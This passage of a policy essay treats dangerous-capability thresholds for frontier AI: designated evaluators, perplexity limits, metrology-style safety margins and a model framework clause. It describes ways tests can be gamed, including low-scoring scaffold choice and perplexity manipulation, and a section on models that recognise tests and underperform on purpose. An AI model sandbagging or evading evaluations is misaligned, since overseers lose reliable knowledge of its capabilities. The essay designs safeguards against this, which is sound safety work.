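A developer can also make the verdict matter less by taking precautions even when it judges that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required above the threshold. This is a good response to a close call when the extra precaution takes little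 effort, but it is harder to rely on when the precaution is delaying a release.

Developers could also keep their discretion but commit to more of their reasoning before they see the results. METR's template suggests publishing two numbers for each danger: a score below which the developer is confident that the model is safe, and its best estimate of the score a dangerous model would get. The developer would use its judgement for results between the two, and would have to explain any decision to treat a model that scored above the second number as safe. For the biology test of Mythos 5.2, two such numbers for feasibility would have answered Mowshowitz's question before the teams started work.

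## Decide whether one evaluator's score should count

A safety framework could specify in advance which score counts, rather than leave mixed results to the developer's judgement. It would name the body that runs the test, the protocol it follows, and the versions of the benchmark and scaffold. The developer would have to act if that body's score reached the indicator score, and no other evaluator's score could trigger the threshold.

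A looser version of this idea is a designated protocol, a set of written instructions that anyone may follow, covering everything from the question set to the number of attempts. A developer, a rival and a university could all run it and should get similar results, which makes mistakes easier to find. But if two of their runs fall on opposite sides of the threshold, someone still has to decide which one counts. With a designated evaluator, that evaluator's run counts, though outsiders may be unable to check its work if the test is secret. Where the questions aren't dangerous, a framework can make the protocol public and treat one body's run as official.

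### What a score chosen in advance prevents

Suppose a model's true score under the protocol is 71%, the indicator score is 70%, and a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run will score below 70% about 31% of the time. If the developer can run the test five times and report the lowest result, the chance of reporting a score below 70% rises to 84%. If the protocol requires the average of all five runs, the chance drops to 13%.

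Choosing the scaffold in advance matters for the same reason. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores differed widely between scaffolds in Liu and Han's tests. A developer who saw results like these before choosing could stay below the threshold by picking a scaffold with a low score. The developer could also propose a weak scaffold from the start, so someone else should write the protocol or at least approve it.

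A fixed protocol also makes scores comparable over time. If two successive models take the same test in the same way, a higher score reflects a better model or luck. And it is clear when the rule is triggered, so an outsider who knows the rule and the score can tell whether the developer followed it. But a 70% threshold still treats scores of 69.9% and 70.1% differently, although the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them.

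### Which bodies could do the job?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has relevant experience because it has evaluated frontier models in partnership with leading American AI organisations. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce told it to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That mandate doesn't give CAISI the power to rule that a company's model has crossed a threshold.

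The UK's AI Security Institute runs demanding tests, such as The Last Ones, but its findings depend on how much access it gets to a model. A 2024 commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's published statements that the institute had received only shallow access to that model. An evaluator with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users later discover with more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. The inference concerns one old model, so it is weak evidence about the institute's access today.

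NIST launched a blind-test programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains that developers can volunteer models for testing on data they can't see. Researchers can also contribute datasets, and NIST will test leading models on them. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Only a few outside models can take part in the first of its four phases.

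AITE has the right design for a designated evaluator, but it doesn't yet test for the main dangers that safety frameworks cover. NIST warns against assuming that the early results predict performance in all real-world uses, and says that publishing a result isn't government approval.

METR has seen confidential evidence inside Anthropic, but the company could redact what METR published. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. If Anthropic carries this out, it will remove one of the main obstacles to outside measurement, though the company would still be granting the access.

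Epoch AI has long run the same tests on many companies' models, but often after release, which is too late to inform the release decision. It also publishes a Capabilities Index with an interval for each model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A framework with a threshold of 155 on this index would still need to specify whether the central estimate or the top of the interval counts.

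Most of these arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants commitments like the companies' safety frameworks to become widely mandated and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

### What the official guidance recommends

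NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, is the closest thing to a common American protocol. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* dates the initial public draft to January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July still links to the draft.

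In their comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers list its principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). Comparability and elicitation can conflict, for example when evaluators choose between a standard scaffold and the best one for each model.

The International Network's document deals with this conflict by separating grading from generation. Evaluators should always use the same grading criteria and graders for every model. How strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test. To find out what a model is capable of, they should let these vary, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

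A protocol for a danger threshold should therefore fix the questions and the grader but not the exact scaffold. It can fix the elicitation effort instead. For example, it might give two engineers a week and a set token budget to improve the setup on 50 tuning tasks, then test the result on 150 tasks they haven't seen. This is much closer to what an attacker would do. But different engineers would find different setups, so some of the spread in scores would return.

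The International Network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft report of the results before they start work on the model. Preregistration prevents some of the cherry-picking that a designated evaluator would prevent, and any evaluator can do it. The Network also suggests numbering each version of a test so that readers can distinguish bug fixes from major design changes. A framework could accept bug fixes automatically and require a review after a major change.

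Both documents have limits for this purpose. Many practices in the International Network's guidance apply to agents, but the guidance leaves the special problems of testing them to other publications. It also excludes tests of how much a model helps people, expert assessments and the interpretation of results. Developers rely on several of these kinds of evidence for their most serious thresholds. The Princeton researchers also want NIST to make reliability a fifth principle, assessed through repeated runs and deliberate changes to prompts and computing conditions. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

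### Objections to a single score

A designated protocol has one set of errors, and repeating it doesn't remove them. If a protocol understates a model's ability by b points, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error after n runs is:

√(b² + σ²/n)

If an evaluator's bias (b) is 5 points and the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 2, the typical error is 5.4 points for one run and 5.0 for the average of 16. Extra runs reduce the random variation but not the bias, which accounts for most of the error.

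Using several evaluators can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of catching a model that is over the threshold and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about one that is below it. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Catches a model over the threshold | False alarm for a model below it |
|---|---|---|
| One designated evaluator | 80% | 10% |
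| Any one of three | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three evaluators to flag a model leads to fewer missed dangerous models and fewer unnecessary safeguards than relying on one evaluator. Acting when any one of the three flags it makes sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. In practice, the benefit of using three evaluators would be smaller because evaluators often share benchmarks and scaffolds. Three evaluators with the same weak scaffold could all miss the same ability.

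A fixed scaffold also becomes outdated. Revising it on a schedule, perhaps every six months, can fix this if the evaluator runs some older models under both the old and new protocols. But the indicator score shouldn't automatically move to keep old and new results in line. If a better scaffold raises a model from 46% to 55%, and the indicator score is 50%, the evaluator has learned that the model is more capable than it seemed. Raising the indicator score by the same nine points would put the model below it again, despite that new evidence.

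Changing a test's questions can change which score is equivalent to the indicator score. Suppose 25 of a test's 500 tasks are impossible because of errors, and the indicator score is 50%, or 250 solved tasks. If the evaluator removes the impossible tasks, the equivalent score becomes 250/475, or 52.6%.

Developers may train their models towards a known test. Near a danger threshold, where a low score can be an advantage, a developer could remove the knowledge the test covers while leaving related knowledge intact. The model might also detect the test and underperform. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private so that they are less likely to end up in training data. Private questions also make it harder to train for a low score.

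Rotating those questions gives further protection, since a developer may learn some of them when an evaluator sends them to its servers. But a new set may be easier or harder than the old one. For the model in the earlier example that averages 60% on 200 tasks, the true averages on two random sets of that size could easily differ by up to 8.6 points (the 95% margin). Running several older models on both sets would show roughly how much to adjust the scores. Keeping the answer key private also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes.

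An evaluator's lack of money or access is a harder problem. The International Network expects outside evaluators to be short of resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice. An evaluator that couldn't afford enough tokens for The Last Ones would report every time that the model failed, which would be misleadingly reassuring. The protocol should therefore state a minimum budget and level of access. If the evaluator doesn't get them, the model should count as untested, and the developer shouldn't be able to treat it as below the threshold.

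These objections are much weaker if the designated score works in only one direction. A valid score above the indicator score would trigger the threshold, but a score below it wouldn't rule out better evidence from elsewhere. If another group reported a higher score and shared its setup, the designated evaluator could rerun that setup on private tasks and publish the result. The framework would keep a single official measurement while still taking outside results into account. It would be less simple, because someone would have to decide which of those results to rerun.

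### Could perplexity be a common yardstick?

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic debated the use of perplexity, a measure that needs no scaffold, sampled answers or answer extraction. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use the measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

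L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ

perplexity = exp(L)

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower values are better. If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text, its perplexity would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. Its average uncertainty would be the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about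 2.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also didn't specify a protocol for measuring perplexity.

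The measure needs both, because perplexity also depends on how it is measured. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.625, so only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard. The choice of text also matters, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

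Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss does not measure improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

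OpenAI's data support this objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the company's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Loss began improving quickly with GPT-5.3, so it would be a more informative warning now than in 2024.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives the letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick could be enough to avoid a limit. If a model gave one correct token in every 1,000 a probability of 10⁻²⁰, its average loss would rise by about 0.046.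 A model with a loss of 0.67 would then measure about 0.72, on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70.

Auditors could catch crude versions of this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to recover hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice blatant cases but doubt everyone would agree on what counts as gaming. A change to the training objective that a company makes for good reasons might also raise its measured loss. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most of the alternatives.

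Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add other limits later. That is a good argument for using a perplexity limit to slow development, but not for replacing dangerous-capability tests, because a pretraining score can't show whether a finished model can help someone make a weapon.

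Kaplan would track loss, along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Measurements of overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring depend heavily on prompts, scaffolds and graders, so companies that adopted them as limits would still have to agree on a testing protocol.

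## Set a safety margin and write the threshold

A safety framework needs a rule for turning the official score into a decision. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists among the open questions how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Inspectors of food, fuel pumps and machine parts face a simpler version of this problem, and metrology, the science of measurement, has standard ways to handle it.

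### How inspectors handle an uncertain measurement

The usual reference is JCGM 106, a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). For a quantity that mustn't be too high, the guide defines the tolerance limit as the highest true value a product may have, and the acceptance limit as the highest reading at which an inspector will pass it. The distance between them is the guard band.

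With no guard band, a product that reads exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being over it. If the inspector moves the acceptance limit to wrongly accept fewer products, they will wrongly reject more, and vice versa.

In guarded acceptance, the inspector passes a product only if the reading is below the tolerance limit by a set margin, called the guard band. The guard band is often twice the standard uncertainty (the equivalent of a standard error), so a product that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. In guarded rejection, the inspector rejects a product only if the reading is above the limit by a set margin. In the guide's example, a police radar has an uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h.

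The two rules differ in who has to prove what. The police must show that the driver broke the law, while a manufacturer must show that its product is within the limit. A developer with a potentially dangerous model is in the manufacturer's position, so guarded acceptance is the better fit. The developer should act when:

score + margin ≥ indicator score

A developer that waits for clear proof of danger is using the speeding rule. That rule also gives the developer a reason to measure poorly, because a less precise test needs a higher score to prove danger. Under guarded acceptance, a less precise test needs a wider margin and triggers action at a lower score, so the developer benefits from measuring well.

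In *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the measurement, because a reading that passes with a narrow guard band can fail with a wider one. ILAC also notes that the people who rely on the result choose the rule and bear the risk of a mistake. In AI, the developer usually writes the rule, but many of the people at risk are outside the company, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer approve the margin.

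The cautious end of an interval is the upper bound for a dangerous capability or a failure rate, and the lower bound for a safeguard's success rate. Suppose a safeguard blocks all 100 harmful requests in a test. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. A safeguard that blocks only 97% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the 95% lower bound is about 97%. The evaluator would need about 300 requests without a failure to show a success rate of at least 99%.

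### A score of 68% when the limit is 70%

Suppose the indicator score is 70% and a model solves 136 of 200 tasks, or 68%. As in the earlier example with three scaffolds, the standard error at this score is 3.3 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore:

68 + 1.645 × 3.3 = 73.4%

This is above 70%, so the developer should act.

The same numbers give the probability that the model's true score is at least 70%. If the evaluator had no reason beforehand to expect one true score more than another, the probability is:

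p = 1 − Φ((70 − 68) / 3.3) = 0.27

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Whether a 27% chance justifies action depends on the cost of each mistake. Waiting has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed crossing, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

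If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p is above 10%. This is the same as using a 90% upper bound. A 95% bound implies that a missed crossing is 19 times as bad. Anyone who picks a confidence level is therefore also deciding how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, and should be able to defend that decision.

Earlier evidence can change p. If the developer had forecast a score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, combining the forecast with the test result would reduce p to about 5%. An optimistic forecast could then let the developer avoid acting, so a framework should either ignore the developer's forecasts or have an outsider approve them.

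A safety margin causes more false alarms. If the framework sets the margin at 5.4 points, the developer acts at any score of 64.6% or more. The table compares this with waiting until the score reaches 70%.

| Model's true score | Chance of acting with no margin | Chance of acting with a 5.4-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 62% | 1% | 22% |
| 66% | 12% | 66% |
| 70% | 50% | 95% |
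| 74% | 90% | 99.9% |

A model with a true score of 62% would trigger action about 22% of the time, even though it is eight points below the indicator score. Using more tasks makes these false alarms less common. With 800 tasks, the margin would be 2.7 points and the same model would trigger action about 0.1% of the time.

### How much could better elicitation add?

OIML's guide assumes that people taking a measurement have already corrected every significant systematic error they know about. AI evaluators can't correct for the elicitation gap because they know that it lowers the score, but not by how much.

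Some of the best recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They gave the models much larger token budgets than usual, summarised earlier work when the record grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt.

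| Benchmark | Usual token budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
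| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. But the methods were deliberately simple, and McFadyen and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. In separate data on 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

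Some of the gain depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. As with pass@k, the larger figure applies when an attacker can easily check each attempt. In both cases, the study counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, though a user without feedback might not know which one to trust.

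Larger budgets don't help on every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that they raised scores unevenly on the Cybench hacking challenges and barely helped on a set of defensive security tasks. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget brought almost no improvement. Hitting the limit is therefore a reason to test a larger budget, but it doesn't prove the model would have succeeded with one.

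Other improvements come from how people use the budget. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), another hacking benchmark, let agents restart failed tasks with lessons from the first attempt, which raised success rates by 5 to 7 points. Raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes also helped substantially, while another 30 minutes helped less.

### An allowance has to be argued for

These gains range from almost nothing to more than 15 points, so no single allowance suits every test. Old results may also be a poor guide to new models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably.

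An evaluator can get a rough estimate by checking how fast the score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this as:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose the model in the worked example had solved 133 tasks after using half its token budget and 136 by the end. Its score would have risen by 1.5 points, a growth rate of about 5 points per tenfold increase. If a likely attacker could use ten times as many tokens, the evaluator might add 5 points.

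This assumes that the trend continues. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* offers some support for this assumption in hacking, since it found that performance on two simulated networks rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power, without a plateau. But the estimate here is based on only three extra tasks, so the true growth rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points. The estimate also leaves out better scaffolds and further training.

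Adding a 5-point margin to the score of 68% raises the chance that the model is at or above 70% from 27% to 82%. The margin can't be derived from an error bar, because an error bar covers only random noise.

The developer therefore has to explain what resources it expects attackers to have, how much elicitation improved similar models' performance, and which methods the evaluators didn't try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to match its elicitation to the resources of the relevant threat actors, but notes that the company could describe those resources in more detail.

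An allowance equal to the average gap will often be too small. In a theoretical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, the highest level of danger that tests detect is a lower bound on the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the shortfall follows this formula:

chance that the shortfall is at most x = 1 − exp(−x / average shortfall)

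If the average shortfall were 5 points, an allowance of 5 points would be enough 63% of the time, and 15 points would be enough 95% of the time. Real tests won't follow this formula exactly, but an evaluator who knows only the average shortfall should still allow for more than the average.

Presenting the allowance as a precise probability would be a mistake. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. That part has seven components, so 95% confidence in its conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each one (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), which is more than anyone can have about the scaffolds people will build next year.

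Giving test results an expiry date can reduce the guesswork in setting a safety margin. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests leaving a margin for better elicitation techniques, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. If a result expires after six months, the margin has to cover only six months of progress in elicitation. An expiry date works less well for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test gives a worse result.

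### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately give wrong answers. A margin calculated from the spread of scores doesn't cover this. If a model could solve 85% of the tasks but deliberately solved about 60% in every scaffold, the interval would be narrow and centred near 60%.

Reading the model's reasoning may reveal the problem, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing more thoroughly when early results are unexpectedly low, because the cause could be a faulty setup or deliberate underperformance.

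When there is credible evidence of underperformance, it is better for the framework to treat the score as invalid and the model as untested than to use a larger margin, because the true score could be almost anything. A model that underperforms without leaving evidence would still have its score accepted, so developers shouldn't rely on a low score alone to rule out a serious danger.

### Is the margin too cautious?

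False alarms can delay useful products and make people take later alarms less seriously. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) accepted slower development as a worthwhile trade-off for larger safety buffers. That trade-off is easier to defend if the first response to an alarm causes little disruption. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers put in place safeguards sufficient for any plausible test result, then continue testing alongside a limited release. Limiting a release for a few weeks is much less disruptive than cancelling a launch, so a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify it.

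The Forum also says that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than doing extra tests. This is a strong argument for more testing after a borderline score, but a weaker one for imposing every safeguard immediately.

The highest score may also be a fluke, or the model may have seen the questions in training. Suppose five evaluators test a model whose true score is 62%, each with a separate set of 200 tasks. With the 5.4-point margin, at least one of them would trigger action 71% of the time. Repeating the highest-scoring test on new, private tasks would cut that chance to about 16% and also expose a score that came from leaked questions. The repeat has to use the same setup or a stronger one.

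Wide intervals are harder to deal with. In the earlier example with three scaffolds, the interval for the average ran from 40% to 80%, so a model that averaged 60% would trigger a limit of 70%. The problem also occurs with very capable models. AISI reports large upper error bars on its estimates of how long a hacking task Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can complete, because both solved nearly all of its longest tasks. AISI would need longer tasks to narrow those error bars, since more runs of the existing ones wouldn't help much.

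Such an interval means the evaluators don't yet know enough, so they should find out more. ILAC describes a rule with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A safety framework can combine the two conditional results into a middle zone, where the developer takes temporary precautions while the evaluator does more testing. The zone needs a deadline and a default result, or a developer could leave a model there indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of models near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they turn up something unexpected, so three weeks is a reasonable deadline.

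### A model clause

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the measurements are uncertain, so that people can tell when they are approaching one. The italicized clause below sets such a threshold for an invented hacking test, and the reasons for it follow. A real framework would need to justify its own numbers.

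1. Test and version. *The evaluator uses version 2 of the Intrusion Test and draws 200 tasks at random from a private pool of 1,000. The indicator score is 70%. If the tasks change, an outside reviewer decides whether the indicator score must change too.* Random sampling lets the evaluator calculate a margin for similar tasks, and the large pool leaves enough for a retest.

2. Evaluators. *A designated outside evaluator runs the test. Anyone else may submit a higher score with the setup and logs.* The developer knows in advance whose score counts but can't ignore better evidence from elsewhere.

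3. Elicitation. *The evaluator tests a version of the model without safeguards. Two engineers spend at least two weeks improving the setup on separate tasks, with at least 20 million tokens per attempt. The evaluator adds 5 points for methods and budgets it did not try, unless it publishes reasons for a different allowance.* Without a minimum effort, a quick and careless test could clear the model.

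4. Grading. *A task counts as solved if an automatic check confirms the result and a review of the logs finds no cheating. Tasks that never ran count as solved. If there is credible evidence that the model underperformed on purpose, its score is invalid.* Counting tasks that never ran as solved is deliberately harsh. It gives everyone a reason to fix technical faults.

5. Bound. *The adjusted score is the measured score, plus the elicitation allowance, plus a noise margin of 5.4 points for 200 tasks or 3.1 points for 600.* A margin fixed in advance leaves nothing to argue about after the test. The World Anti-Doping Agency also sets a fixed guard band for all its laboratories, according to ILAC, though it uses the band to avoid false accusations.

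6. Middle zone. *If the measured score is 70% or more, the developer applies full safeguards. If only the adjusted score is 70% or more, or the score is invalid, the developer immediately limits access to approved testers. The evaluator then has 21 days to retest the model on 600 new tasks. If the new adjusted score is 70% or more, or there is no valid result by the deadline, the developer applies full safeguards.* The default removes any benefit from delay.

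7. Conflicting scores. *If another evaluator submits a higher score that would trigger action, the model enters the middle zone while the designated evaluator repeats that setup on new tasks. A lower score does not cancel a higher one unless the logs show a fault.* A lower score may just reflect weaker elicitation.

8. Retesting. *The developer gets one retest. A result expires after six months, when the developer makes the model more capable, or when a new method raises a similar model's score by 5 points or more.* If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly passing one retest, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

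The model that solved 136 of 200 tasks has a measured score of 68% and an adjusted score of 78.4% (68 + 5 + 5.4). This puts it in the middle zone, so the developer limits access and the 21 days begin.

For the retest, the evaluator uses ten times as many tokens per attempt. This budget matches what a likely attacker could afford, so the evaluator reduces the allowance to 2 points, which now covers only scaffolds and tools it hasn't tried, and publishes its reasons. With 600 tasks, the noise margin is 3.1 points.

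If the model solves 378 tasks, or 63%, its adjusted score is 68.1% and the developer can release it for up to six months before the next test. If it solves 396, or 66%, the adjusted score is 71.1% and the developer must apply full safeguards, even though the measured score is below 70%.
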